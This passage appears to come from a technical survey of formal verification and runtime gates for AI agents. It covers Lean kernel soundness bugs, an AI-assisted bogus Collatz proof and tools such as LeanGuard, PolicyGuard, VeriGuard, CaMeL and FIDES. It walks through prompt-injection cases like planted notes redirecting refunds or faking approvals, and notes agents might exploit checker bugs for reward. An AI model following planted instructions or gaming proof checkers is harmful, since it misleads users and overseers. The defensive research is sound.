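People can also advertise more than they have proved. Cryspen, a company that specialises in verified cryptography, promoted its library libcrux as offering "the highest level of assurance". On 5 February 2026, Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* reported vulnerabilities in libcrux and in a related library, hpke-rs. One of the worst was a 32-bit message counter in hpke-rs that silently returned to zero after about 4.3 billion messages. This kind of encryption needs a new number for every message, and repeating one can let an attacker read or forge messages.

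Cryspen replied a week later in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026). The company maintained that it always explains what it verifies, against which specifications and under which trust assumptions. It had also begun revising its documentation to state the guarantees more exactly. According to the reply, the bugs it discussed were in fallback code and an unverified wrapper, and nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code.

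Symbolic Software took this as an invitation. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (the post's name for Cryspen is "CE Labs") presents two errors in the formal specification of ML-KEM and one false lemma. The first error concerns a step that expands a d-bit number y back to a larger range:

    standard:             (3329·y + 2^(d−1)) / 2^d,  rounded down
    Cryspen's specification:  (3329·y + 1664) / 2^d,  rounded down

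Rounding a quotient to the nearest whole number requires adding half the divisor before dividing. The specification instead adds 1664, a number apparently copied from the opposite step, where it is correct because the divisor is 3329. For d = 4 and y = 1, the standard gives 208 and the specification gives 312. Symbolic Software slightly overstates the error when it claims that the formulas disagree on every input, since for d = 11 they agree on 1,408 of the 2,048 possible inputs.

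The program used the correct formula, so a proof that it matched the specification should have failed. But the build settings admitted that module, accepting its proofs without checking them, while Cryspen's status page listed the module as verified. The false lemma stated that numbers from 0 to 4,095 fit into a single bit. The build didn't catch it because it skipped slow proofs by default, and Symbolic Software found no automated run that enabled them.

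Both sides have a point. These three errors did not make the shipped program compute wrong values, and most of the dangerous bugs lay outside the proofs. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026), the critics' research paper, counts thirteen vulnerabilities, nine of them in unverified code, including one that caused real decryption failures in Signal. But users could not tell from the status page which proofs anyone had checked, and code with an unchecked proof is not verified. In April, Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* (2026) raised the count to sixteen across six projects and also examined Hax, a trusted component from Cryspen that translates Rust into the proof language F*.

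The parties also disagree about conduct. According to Symbolic Software, Cryspen blocked its account, closed its proposed fixes as not made in good faith, and later adopted them. Bhargavan afterwards told The Register that "we did not do great with these advisories", as quoted in flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*.

A clean build set to fail on any skipped proof would have exposed all three errors. *Did you prove it?*, the Lean community's checklist for people who believe they have proved something, covers whether the project compiles and whether Lean is checking the proof at all.

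### Bugs in the checkers

A soundness bug in a kernel lets someone prove a contradiction, from which any statement follows. Lean's developers fixed several such bugs in the summer of 2026. Patrick Hulin found the first, which was fixed in July, with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the release notes (Lean, 2026). Exploiting that bug required running malicious code in the same process as the kernel, where cruder attacks were already possible. Lean's recommended tool for untrusted proofs, comparator, was immune. It compares the submission with a trusted copy of the theorem and checks the proof separately from the code that produced it.

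The next one got past comparator. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing odd numbers n by 3n + 1. In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, skybrian reproduces the developers' explanation that the kernel dropped some parameters before checking them when it handled certain nested definitions, so a proof could hide a meaningless expression in those parameters. The developers had a fix ready an hour after receiving the report.

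An independent kernel would not necessarily have caught this. Nanoda, the main external kernel, did check the place that Lean's kernel skipped, but a version only a week out of date had an unrelated bug, which the hidden expression also exploited. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda. A third kernel, lean4lean, had the same bug as Lean's kernel because its developers had ported that part of the code from it. Lean's August release fixed further soundness bugs, one of which also affected comparator users.

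Checking a proof with several kernels protects best against accidental errors. An agent rewarded for any accepted proof may look for one that exploits bugs in two kernels at once, so users need current versions of independently developed kernels. After the Collatz case, Lean's developers announced more testing and more independent checkers.

Faults outside the kernel can also mislead users. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a bogus proof that Lean 4.33.1 marked as checked because of a fault in a low-level function for cutting text strings. SMT solvers are larger than a proof assistant's kernel, and users of tools such as Dafny and GNATprove usually have to trust the solvers' answers. TBTL's *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver* describes a misplaced overflow check in the solver cvc5 that could invalidate the verification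 of some cryptographic programs.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The largest public test of independent checking came in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns where the Riemann zeta function equals zero and has consequences for how prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, too many for any person to read.

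The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis the next day. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), they used two comparison tools to confirm that the theorem exactly matches Mathlib's existing RiemannHypothesis. Andrew Sutherland of MIT compiled all 175,187 modules and ran them through the kernel again. The main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

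Several kernels then accepted the proof. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* gives the usual reason for trusting such agreement: kernels written in different programming languages are unlikely to contain the same bug. The Collatz case weakens this argument for proofs that an AI helped to write. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes two further safeguards in the certification. The communities ran the checks on an inert export, a plain data file in which no code from the original could run. Two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, also come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof.

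Mathlib's definition existed before the proof, and mathematicians agree on what it means, so anyone who doubts the result can read a short definition instead of 17 million lines. A shop has no such definition of its returns policy, and checking the proof with a second kernel cannot supply one. If the policy were formalized incorrectly, every kernel would still accept a valid proof about it.

### Does verification only move trust elsewhere?

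Verification moves trust from the code to its specifications and the verification tools, so how much it helps depends on how trustworthy those are compared with the code. SymCrypt's core specifications are about a sixth as long as its verified code and easier to judge, and Lean's kernel checks the much longer proofs so that a reviewer doesn't have to. The reviewer must still trust the translator and the compiler, but many other projects use those too. When Hulin and Kumar exposed bugs in Lean's kernel, every Lean user benefited from the fixes.

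The gain from verification is much smaller when the specification is about as long as the program. For example, the rule that a refund must lie between zero and the amount paid is as long as the code that enforces it. Verification then mostly provides a second, independent statement of the rule, which can still expose a mistake in the rule or the code. It helps least when most of the risk lies outside the program, as when a shop's payment provider sometimes issues a refund twice.

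The objection is strongest when nobody knows what the trusted base contains. Users of libcrux had a list of verified modules, but the list was wrong, and the word "verified" gave them a reason not to look further. A team can prevent this by publishing a list of the unverified parts and having its build regenerate the list after every change. A shop should then spend most of its review time on its refund policy and its connection to the payment provider, because no other user of the same tools will inspect those.

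## Checking each action before it is carried out

A verified refund checker protects a shop only if it runs before every refund. Software called a gate ensures this. It sits between the model and its tools and allows or blocks each proposed tool call. Dantas and colleagues consider such runtime monitoring the most mature way to enforce rules on agents, although its guarantees cover only single steps or short stretches of a task.

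*LeanGuard* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a customer who wants to exchange an item. An attacker has planted a note in one of the tool results that the agent reads. The note claims that the customer has already approved the exchange and directs the price difference to the attacker's gift card. Without a gate to check its actions, the agent follows the note.

### What the gate does with a call

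LeanGuard, the gate that the team built, handles the exchange call in four steps:

1. The surrounding software intercepts the call before the tool receives it and treats it as untrusted data.
2. An adapter, written for the shop's database, looks up the facts that the rules need, such as who owns the order and which payment methods are on the account.
3. A Lean program evaluates the rules, using the call, these facts and a log of earlier events.
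4. If the rules allow the call, the gate logs it as under way, passes it to the tool and then logs the outcome. Otherwise the tool never receives it.

The planted note doesn't affect the verdict, because the adapter takes its facts from the database and never from text the model read or wrote. Even the customer's approval has to come from a separate confirmation screen. The gate ties each confirmation to one action, its exact arguments and the details the customer saw, and accepts it only once, so approving one exchange can't authorize a different one or repeat the same one. The gate also logs each call before running it, so a refund whose outcome is unknown still counts as made.

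The gate has to deny a call when a fact it needs is missing. Suppose a rule allows refunds on orders that are not under investigation. If the database doesn't respond and the software treats the missing answer as "false", then "not under investigation" comes out true, and the shop issues the refund because its database is down. LeanGuard distinguishes a failed lookup from "false" and denies the call after any such error. This also blocks some harmless calls. Of the 1,702 calls that LeanGuard stopped in customer-service tests, 72 triggered a fault in the adapter's price handling.

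A gate is also useless if the agent can get around it, for example by changing an order with a shell command. LeanGuard therefore stops every call whose effects it cannot determine, including general shell commands. The agent's replies to the customer are harder to check because they aren't tool calls. In prompt injection tests, 289 attacks succeeded despite LeanGuard. The gate allowed no changes to records in any of these runs, and in 158 it allowed no calls at all. The harm was in the replies, which included false bill amounts and requests for passport details under a pretext.

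### Rules about what happened earlier

Some rules, such as the rule that the order must belong to the customer, can be checked using only the current call and the database. Others depend on earlier events. For example, a booking call that the customer confirmed can be identical to one that the customer never confirmed. A gate that checks only the call will either block the confirmed booking or allow the unconfirmed one.

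Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *PolicyGuard*, calculate what this costs. Let A be the call, H the history before it, and p the probability that the call complies, given both. A gate that sees only A and estimates this probability has a mean squared error of at least

    E[p(1 − p)] + E[Var(p | A)]

The left term remains even for a gate that sees the whole history, while the right term is the error added by ignoring that history. If half of all identical booking calls follow a confirmation and half don't, p is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second. The left term is then 0 and the right term is 1/4, the same error as answering "50%" every time. Kang and colleagues count 29 of the 43 requirements in an airline policy as dependent on the dialogue or on earlier tool results.

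LeanGuard expresses such rules with three operators that look back from the current call:

    previous p     p held at the event just before
    once p         p held at some earlier event
    p since q      q held at some earlier event,
                   and p has held at every event after it

The rule that no refund happens before the identity check becomes "refund ⇒ once identity_checked". It forbids the same traces as the "weak until" formula, but it is in the form a gate needs, since the gate only has to look back when a refund arrives. "Since" handles approvals that can go stale. For example, an exchange might require that the order has stayed unchanged since the customer confirmed:

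| Event | "unchanged since confirmed" |
|---|---|
| Customer confirms the exchange | true |
| Agent looks up the delivery address | true |
| The price in the order changes | false |
| Agent calls the exchange tool | false, so the gate denies the call |

A monitor needs to store only one bit per order, recording whether "p since q" was true after the previous event, instead of rereading the log each time. After a new event, "p since q" is true if q holds at that event, or if p holds at that event and the stored bit is true.

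Each operator can also have a scope and a time window. A scope can limit "the previous lookup" to lookups of the same order, even if the agent has looked up ten others in between. A time window can require a confirmation to be less than ten minutes old.

### How LeanGuard reaches a verdict

A LeanGuard policy consists of permits, requirements and prohibitions. The gate combines them as follows:

    allow  ⇔  at least one permit holds
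              and every requirement holds
              and no prohibition holds
              and no rule ended in an error

If no permit covers a tool, the top line is false, so the gate denies anything that the policy's author forgot to mention. A broad permit cannot override an unmet requirement. Here is the formula applied to the exchange, before and after the agent asks the customer:

| Part of the policy | Call with the attacker's card | Call after confirmation |
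|---|---|---|
| Permit: the agent may use the exchange tool | holds | holds |
| Requirement: the customer is authenticated and owns the order | holds | holds |
| Requirement: the order has arrived and had no earlier exchange | holds | holds |
| Requirement: the payment method is on the account | fails | holds |
| Requirement: the customer confirmed this exact exchange | fails | holds |
| Prohibitions | none in the retail policy | none |
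| Errors | none | none |
| Verdict | deny | allow |

Sankar and colleagues used LeanLTL, a Lean library for temporal logic, to define what each operator means, separately from the evaluator program that computes verdicts. They proved that, for every policy and every history, the evaluator returns "allow" exactly when the formula is true under those definitions. Lean checks the proofs once, when somebody builds the policy, so they don't slow down individual calls.

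The agent therefore cannot make a change that the policy denies, provided that the adapter reports the database accurately and every consequential call passes through the gate. The theorem doesn't show that the Lean policy matches the written one. A model drafted the 45 rules for the retail, airline and telecom agents, and people corrected them. The theorem also doesn't cover how a conversation is converted into a record of consent. In the experiments, a separate model call replaced the confirmation screen, and some of its records were wrong. One approval, for instance, omitted the customer's payment limit.

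### LeanGuard's results and costs

The team tested LeanGuard on the customer-service tasks of τ²-bench with five small and medium-sized Qwen models. Without LeanGuard, the agents made at least 33 forbidden calls that changed the database, in 28 of 1,390 runs. There may have been more, because replaying a run cannot establish whether the customer had consented. In 16 of the 33, the only broken rule was about earlier events, so a gate that checked just the call and the current state would have missed them. With LeanGuard, there were no forbidden calls. This follows from the design, so the result mainly confirms that the implementation works.

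Task success fell from 72.7% to 68.9% when the gate reported only that it had not executed a call. When it also named the broken rule and gave a hint, success was 70.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. Success fell most on the retail tasks, by about eight percentage points even with hints.

Since the Lean rules cover only part of the written policy, the team also had a language model judge the runs against the full text. The judge flagged violations in 9.7% of unguarded runs and 6.5% of runs with the gate and hints. An audit of the 88 flagged runs in the guarded group showed that the judge had ignored facts in the database in some cases. Other verdicts concerned rules missing from the Lean policy, such as not transferring a customer to a human too early, and a few resulted from faulty consent records.

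LeanGuard had larger effects on DTap, a benchmark for prompt injection, both in stopping attacks and in blocking harmless tasks. Attacks that gave the agent malicious instructions directly succeeded in 57.9% of runs without LeanGuard and 5.9% with it. For instructions hidden in data, the rate fell from 22.3% to 3.8%. But success on harmless tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%, because the team let the agents read records but not change them. In travel, finance and legal work, the guarded agents completed no harmless tasks. The medical agents couldn't register patients, which accounts for about half of the lost tasks. Excluding the medical domain, success on harmless tasks fell from 60.2% to 24.3%.

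Telecom tasks rarely require changes. On these tasks, the success rate for harmless requests stayed at 75%, while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%. This shows that the gate does little to hinder harmless tasks when the permissions fit the work. However, a read-only agent cannot carry out most attacks, even without temporal logic. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well LeanGuard would protect a shop's agent, which must be able to change orders.

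When a call is denied, the customer still doesn't get an exchange. With hints, agents later met the missing requirement and completed 48 of 526 denied actions, compared with 34 of 620 without hints. LeanGuard can also look for a permitted call by itself. Given a list of acceptable edits, Lean tries each one until it can prove the policy allows the result. If a customer has spent 60 of a 100-unit budget and the agent proposes to spend another 70, Lean can reduce the amount to 40, provided the task permits a smaller purchase.

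Sankar and colleagues ran this search on recorded denials. Of 1,613 denied calls, 252 were denied because of the values they contained and could in principle be repaired by editing those values. The rest needed an earlier step, the customer's approval or a different tool, or should not have been made at all. Lean found a provably permitted edit for 88 of the 252, typically in two milliseconds. In 64 cases, the edit sent a refund to the original payment method. No agent received these repairs during a run, so their effect on task success is unknown. The proof shows only that the policy permits the edited call. People have to define which edits are acceptable so that the call still matches what the customer wants.

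### AgentSpec and VeriGuard

A gate can also work without a proof assistant. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, designed a small language in which each rule names an event that triggers it, a condition to check and a response. This rule makes the user confirm any bank transfer to somebody outside the family:

    rule @inspect_transfer
    trigger Transfer
    check !is_to_family_member
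    enforce user_inspection
    end

Besides asking the user, an AgentSpec rule can stop the agent, run a fixed action or prompt the model to reconsider. AgentSpec hooks into the agent's loop before each action, after each result and at the end of the task. Unlike LeanGuard, it allows a call if no rule applies, so a forgotten rule leads to a violation instead of a needless denial.

In tests with code-writing agents, AgentSpec intercepted more than 90% of risky programs. A simulated household robot carried out none of the hazardous instructions when it had the rules, but without them it carried out 79% of those that involved breaking or dropping things. With the rules, its success rate on safe tasks fell only from 58.6% to 54.3%. Self-driving software obeyed the rules in all eight traffic scenarios. Checking a condition took one to three milliseconds, compared with about 10 to 25 seconds for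 a whole run. But Wang and colleagues wrote the rules from descriptions of the risks used in the tests, so the results show what good rules can achieve against anticipated dangers.

The conditions are ordinary Python functions, and nobody proves that "is_to_family_member" does what its name suggests. Letting a model write them is quick but risky. When OpenAI's o1 turned "do not pour liquids to prevent unsafe results" into a rule, the rule banned all pouring, including watering plants. Its rule against collisions made the car brake abruptly for any obstacle within five metres.

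VeriGuard adds the missing proof. Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, have a language model write the policy as a Python function, together with conditions that the function must satisfy. The model then looks for ambiguities in the request and settles them with the user, or by itself if no user is available. After that, the function has to pass generated tests. Finally Nagini, a verifier for Python, tries to prove that the function satisfies its conditions, and the model revises the code if the proof fails. For the refund limit, the statement to prove could be

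    {asked ≥ 0 and paid ≥ 0}  policy(asked, paid)  {allowed ⇒ asked ≤ paid}

The braces enclose the precondition and the postcondition. All the proving happens before deployment, so while the agent works, the system only has to run the finished function on each proposed action.

The weak point is how "asked" and "paid" get their values. In VeriGuard, a language model fills them in from the agent's inputs and outputs. The proof does not cover this step, which is the one an attacker is most likely to target. If planted text causes the model to record that the customer paid 500 when the real amount is 40, the verified function follows its rule and approves a refund of 500.

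On Agent Security Bench, a collection of attacks on tool-using agents, VeriGuard reduced the average attack success rate from around 50% or more to zero for each of four models. A simpler defence also reduced it to zero by giving another model the same information and asking whether the action complied with the policy. But agents completed more of their tasks under VeriGuard. With Claude Sonnet 4, for example, the agent completed 85.1% of its tasks under VeriGuard and 68.3% under the simpler defence.

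Verification may account for little of this advantage. When Miculicich and colleagues added VeriGuard's components one at a time, attack success reached zero before they added the formal proof. The results also depended heavily on how the system responded to a violation. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the agent completed 38.1% of tasks when the system blocked the offending action. Telling the agent what was wrong and letting it make a new plan raised this to 62.1%, but 11.9% of attacks then succeeded. Combining the new plan with a block on the suspicious tool call stopped all attacks, and the agent completed 63.3% of tasks. The proof does add assurance about inputs that the benchmark doesn't contain.

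### What the trace has to record

Checking a rule about earlier events also requires a log that records them. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* tested this by replaying recorded runs through MonPoly, an established monitor for temporal logic. The runs came from AgentDojo, a prompt injection benchmark with banking, travel and office tasks, and from STAC, a set of 483 attacks in which a series of harmless-looking tool calls leads to a harmful one.

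The study used five general rules, each requiring prior approval for one kind of risky action, such as deleting, paying or sending data out. At least one rule fired on 71.8% of the STAC attacks and on 70.1% of the AgentDojo attacks that had succeeded against GPT-4o. But the rules also fired on 29.3% of harmless AgentDojo runs (79.2% in banking), which is far too many for a check that blocks actions.

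The problem came from the benchmark rather than the logic. An AgentDojo run contains only one user message, at the start, so the user never gets a chance to approve anything. The rule "no payment without earlier approval" therefore forbids every payment, and a list of forbidden words would produce the same verdicts. A different monitor wouldn't have helped either, since four monitors, one of them formally verified, flagged exactly the same 347 STAC attacks. In τ-bench recordings, where customers reply to the agent, 52.5% of runs contain an explicit approval before a database change.

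The rules became more precise where the log contained more useful facts. For example, in two banking runs the agent reads the inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money with a final call of the same form. In one run it pays a supplier who appears in the transaction history, while in the other it pays an account that appears only in an attacker's email. A rule that flags only payments to accounts with no earlier entry in the records reduced false alarms on harmless banking runs from 44% to 24%, but detection also fell from 79.2% to 70.0%.

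An attacker can defeat this rule by planting a line of text formatted like a transaction record. In the test, one such line made the attacker's account look familiar in 94% of the runs that the rule had flagged. The repaired rule accepts an account as familiar only if it appears in the result of a lookup that the agent actually made. This stopped every planted line without changing detection or false alarms. The original and repaired rules gave identical results on runs without planted lines, so only tests that include planted lines can distinguish them. The repair fails if the attacker controls the lookup tool. Systems that label every piece of data with its origin address the problem more generally.

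None of the attack collections recorded real times, so the researchers wrote their own logs to test rules with deadlines. One rule allowed an agent to export data only within 24 hours of the user's consent. MonPoly accepted an export 12 hours after consent and rejected the same export after 48 hours. The study proposes that future benchmarks record twelve facts about every event, including the time, the recipient, the source of the data, any approval, and the state before and after. A company can log the same facts for its own agent, since the software that passes on a tool call can record most of them with little extra work.

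### Commercial policy engines

Amazon Web Services sells a gate of this kind as part of Bedrock AgentCore, its platform for running agents. According to Amazon's documentation, a gateway outside the agent's code checks each tool call against rules written in Cedar, the same language as the rules that Mondl and colleagues generated from policy documents. Cedar denies any request that no permit covers, and a single matching prohibition overrides every permit, much as in LeanGuard's formula. Customers can describe a rule in ordinary language and have a model draft the Cedar version. Automated reasoning then checks whether the draft is too permissive, too strict or impossible to satisfy.

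Amazon's engineers have written a model of Cedar in Lean and proved properties of it, including that a prohibition always overrides a permission. The engine that customers use is a separate program in Rust. The engineers compare its results with the Lean model's on large numbers of generated requests, so the evidence that the proofs apply to the engine comes from testing. Because Cedar keeps no record of earlier requests, a shop whose rules use "once" or "since" has to supply the history with each request.

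A separate Amazon product, Automated Reasoning checks, examines what a model writes. It turns a policy document into logical rules, translates the model's answer into the same logic and reports whether the two agree. This could catch an agent that misstates the returns policy, which a gate on tool calls cannot do. But a language model does the translating, and a translation error can make the result wrong.

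### Gates that use another model as the judge

Many rules concern the conversation. An airline agent may have to offer insurance and get an answer before booking, and customers can accept or decline in many ways. PolicyGuard uses a second language model to judge whether such rules have been followed. Before each tool call that would change the database, this model reads the whole conversation, the written policy and a checklist for that tool. It marks each requirement as met or not met, then either passes the call or blocks it and tells the agent what to do next.

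Kang and colleagues tried this on 50 airline tasks and compared it with ToolGuard, which checks calls with generated Python code that has no access to the conversation. The table gives the share of tasks that agents completed in all four attempts.

| Agent and judge | No gate | ToolGuard | PolicyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46% | 52% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 58% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 44% | 60% |

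With 50 tasks, the gain for any single model could partly be luck, but the gains across all three models together support a real improvement. On retail and telecom tasks, GPT-5.4 gained only about one percentage point. ToolGuard lost ground because it blocked many legitimate changes. PolicyGuard did better because it had access to the conversation. When the researchers hid the dialogue from a simpler version of PolicyGuard, the agent failed all 104 attempts at tasks that required a change. The comparison therefore isn't evidence against formal rules in general, since LeanGuard's rules can use a confirmation if something has recorded it.

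An attacker can mislead a judge that reads the conversation by planting false claims in it. In 24 of the airline tasks, the agent should refuse the customer's request. With PolicyGuard, the GPT-5.4 agent handled all 24 correctly in all four attempts. That number fell to 21 when the customer falsely claimed that a supervisor had approved the request, and to 22 when a planted system note said the action was approved in advance. Without PolicyGuard, the numbers were 18 and 16, respectively. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that PolicyGuard makes compliance more likely but does not guarantee it.

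A shop can use both kinds of gate and require both to approve each call. Coded rules can enforce the refund limit and the identity check and confirm that the order belongs to the customer, while a model judges whether the agent explained the options properly. If a planted note misled the model, the rules would still block a refund above the limit. The shop can also move requirements from the model to the coded rules by changing how it collects the facts. If customers confirm an exchange by pressing a button that shows the item, the price and the payment method, the rules can check the resulting record exactly, and no model has to interpret what "sure, go ahead" referred to.

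## Tracking where data came from

A user asks an agent to summarize recent emails about a project and send the summary to their manager. One of the emails comes from an attacker and tells the agent to send the newest message in the mailbox to an outside address. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) uses a case like this to show that rules about single actions can miss an attack. The agent is allowed to read and send email, so a gate that checks each call on its own would allow the theft. A gate that forbids all sending after the agent has read anything, as in Schneider's example, would block the theft but would also keep the summary from reaching the manager.

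Attackers often exploit this gap. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* cites reported success rates above 90% for STAC, the collection of attacks built from harmless-looking calls.

### Labels and how they combine

Information-flow control attaches labels to data, works out labels for everything derived from that data, and checks them before an action has any outside effect. Agents need two kinds of label. An integrity label marks data as trusted or untrusted, where untrusted means an attacker could have written some of it. A confidentiality label lists who may read the data.

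When an agent mixes data, the result gets the more cautious label, called the join (⊔):

    trusted ⊔ untrusted  =  untrusted
    {Ana, Ben} ⊔ {Ana, Ben, customer}  =  {Ana, Ben}

The second line keeps only the people who may read both sources.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes two rules that cover most tool calls. The first allows a call if only trusted data influenced the decision to make it. The second allows a call that sends data out if every recipient is permitted to read that data. A refund must satisfy the first rule. An email can satisfy either, because a user whose own request led to the call presumably meant to share the data.

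Suppose Ana works in a shop and Ben is her manager. She asks an agent to read the internal note on an order and the customer's latest email, then send Ben a summary.

| Tool call | Label on the data | Label on everything read so far | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the internal note | trusted; Ana, Ben | trusted; Ana, Ben | allowed |
| 2. Read the customer's email | untrusted; Ana, Ben, customer | untrusted; Ana, Ben | allowed |
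| 3. Send the summary to Ben | untrusted; Ana, Ben | unchanged | allowed, since Ben may read it |
| 3. Or, after an injection, send the note to a stranger | untrusted; Ana, Ben | unchanged | denied |

The check doesn't need to recognize the attack, but it would also deny a harmless reply to the customer, even a bare "thank you". This is because the customer is not allowed to read the internal note, and the software cannot tell which texts the model drew on. Once a model has read tainted text, the safe assumption is that everything it writes afterwards is tainted. Some researchers try to narrow the label by finding the few messages that influenced an answer and having the model write it again from those alone.

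### Non-interference

The strictest standard for secrecy is non-interference. Take two versions of the stored data, d₁ and d₂, that differ only in their secrets. An agent satisfies non-interference if outsiders observe the same thing in both cases, given the same random choices:

    d₁ and d₂ agree on public data  ⇒  observed(d₁) = observed(d₂)

Non-interference compares what the agent did with what it would have done with different data, so, as with the discount offered only to customers who had complained, no single trace can satisfy or violate it. But a verifier can examine two copies of a system model side by side, which turns non-interference into a safety property of the pair.

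Costa and colleagues show that label checks can enforce explicit secrecy, a weaker property than non-interference. It requires the publicly visible results to stay the same if the calls the agent actually made are replayed on data with different secrets. It ignores that different secrets could have led the agent to make different calls, so an outsider who can see which calls it makes may still learn something. One yes-or-no choice reveals at most one bit, but twenty can identify one value among a million. Costa and colleagues accept this because enforcing non-interference would essentially mean banning every publicly visible call after the agent has read a secret. Their model also leaves out information leaked through timing and message length.

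### CaMeL

Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) separates planning from reading. It builds on a design with two language models that the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023. A privileged model sees the user's request and plans the tool calls. A quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains the system with a request to find Bob's address in the last email and remind him of a meeting. The privileged model turns this into a short program, roughly:

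    email   = get_last_email()
    address = quarantined_model("Find Bob's address", email)
    send_email(to = address, subject = "Meeting tomorrow")

The privileged model writes the program before any software opens the email, so planted text cannot add a step. The text can still cause the quarantined model to return the attacker's address, which was a flaw in Willison's original design. To guard against this, CaMeL runs the program in its own interpreter, which records where each value came from and who may read it. Because "address" comes from an untrusted email, it is also untrusted, and the rule for sending email requires a trusted recipient. If the address isn't already trusted under the user's policy, the system can ask the user.

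On AgentDojo, CaMeL brings the success rate of attacks close to zero. It also reduces the number of tasks completed, by an amount that depends on the model. In *CaMeLoT*, Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) ran the benchmark's 97 tasks without attacks, using Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5, and CaMeL completed 49. In another 22, CaMeL permitted the program, but it didn't do what the user wanted. A stronger planning model would probably reduce these failures. CaMeL blocked most of the remaining tasks. The researchers didn't test Haiku without CaMeL, so we don't know how many tasks it would have completed on its own.

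CaMeL's guarantee is based on an argument about its design, and its developers left formal verification to future work. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) objects that CaMeL's programs are written in a subset of Python, whose flexible types and exceptions make it hard to prove in advance where information can flow.

### FIDES

A program written in advance cannot easily react to what the agent finds. Microsoft's FIDES, built by Costa and colleagues, lets the model choose each tool call as it goes but hides untrusted results from it. When a tool returns data with a more restrictive label than anything already in the model's context, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool without seeing its contents, so its context stays trusted.

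When the model needs to know what a variable contains, it can open the variable, but this taints its context and rules out refunds and other consequential actions from then on. It can instead ask an isolated model a question that must be answered in a fixed format, such as yes or no for "Does any of these emails ask for a meeting?" FIDES adds the format to the label, and a policy can let a yes-or-no answer influence an action even if it comes from untrusted text. An attacker may be able to flip the answer and add an unwanted meeting to the calendar, but one bit is too little to carry new instructions.

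Costa and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Against an undefended agent, 152 attacks succeeded. Once the software checked labels before each call, none did, whether or not the agent used FIDES's variables. The variables made a difference to how many tasks the agent could still complete when there was no attack:

| Tasks completed | No defence | Label checks alone | FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
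| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
| Average of the four | 84.3% | 41.9% | 50.0% |

FIDES did worse on travel because many travel tools are allowed to run in an untrusted context anyway, and GPT-4o often mishandled the variables. With o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, and its average lead over label checks alone grew from 8 to 16 percentage points. Better models won't recover all the lost performance, because many of the banking tasks ask the agent to follow instructions in a file, which the checks are meant to prevent.

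The result of zero successful attacks also depends on correct labels. The researchers marked a data field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it, so the test shows that the enforcement works when the labels are correct. Labelling the data in a real mailbox correctly is harder. For example, the researchers assumed that only the sender and recipients of an email are allowed to read it, although someone may have shared it more widely. Attacks that only change text also remain possible. A planted instruction could make the isolated model write an empty summary, which the agent would then send to the right person.

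### Changing plans and asking the user

AgentDojo suits systems that plan in advance, because only 6 of its 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan along the way. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) introduced 60 tasks that all require such changes. Many real tasks do too, as when a buyer reaches a checkout page and finds they must log in first. On the *AgentDyn* tasks, CaMeL stopped every attack with each of four models but completed no tasks. An undefended GPT-4o agent completed 53% of the tasks, and 38% of the attacks on it succeeded.

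CaMeL scored zero partly because Li and colleagues instructed the agents never to ask the user for confirmation, which is how CaMeL handles exceptions. But CaMeL also writes its program before the agent has seen the checkout page, so the program can't include a step that only the page reveals. Li and colleagues didn't test FIDES, which can change its plan but may have to taint its context to do so.

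Kolluri and colleagues report a loss of up to 30% in completed tasks for FIDES and CaMeL on AgentDojo, but they consider the usual comparison unfair. It compares a protected agent that never requests human approval with an unprotected one that nobody would deploy without human approval of its riskier actions. They therefore measure TCR@k, the share of tasks an agent completes with at most k approvals per task. In their view, earlier studies compared TCR@0 for protected agents with TCR@∞ for unprotected ones. Even simple label checks reduced the approvals needed by a factor of up to 1.5, with no loss in completed tasks, because only calls that the software cannot clear need approval.

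The agent Prudentia extends FIDES by telling the model about the labels and rules, so it can plan around them. Compared with FIDES, it raised task completion without human help by up to 9% and reduced approvals by a factor of up to 1.9. Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data instead of approving each call. If a harmless email lists ten things to do, one endorsement replaces ten approvals. But if an attacker has added an eleventh item and the user overlooks it, the agent trusts that item too.

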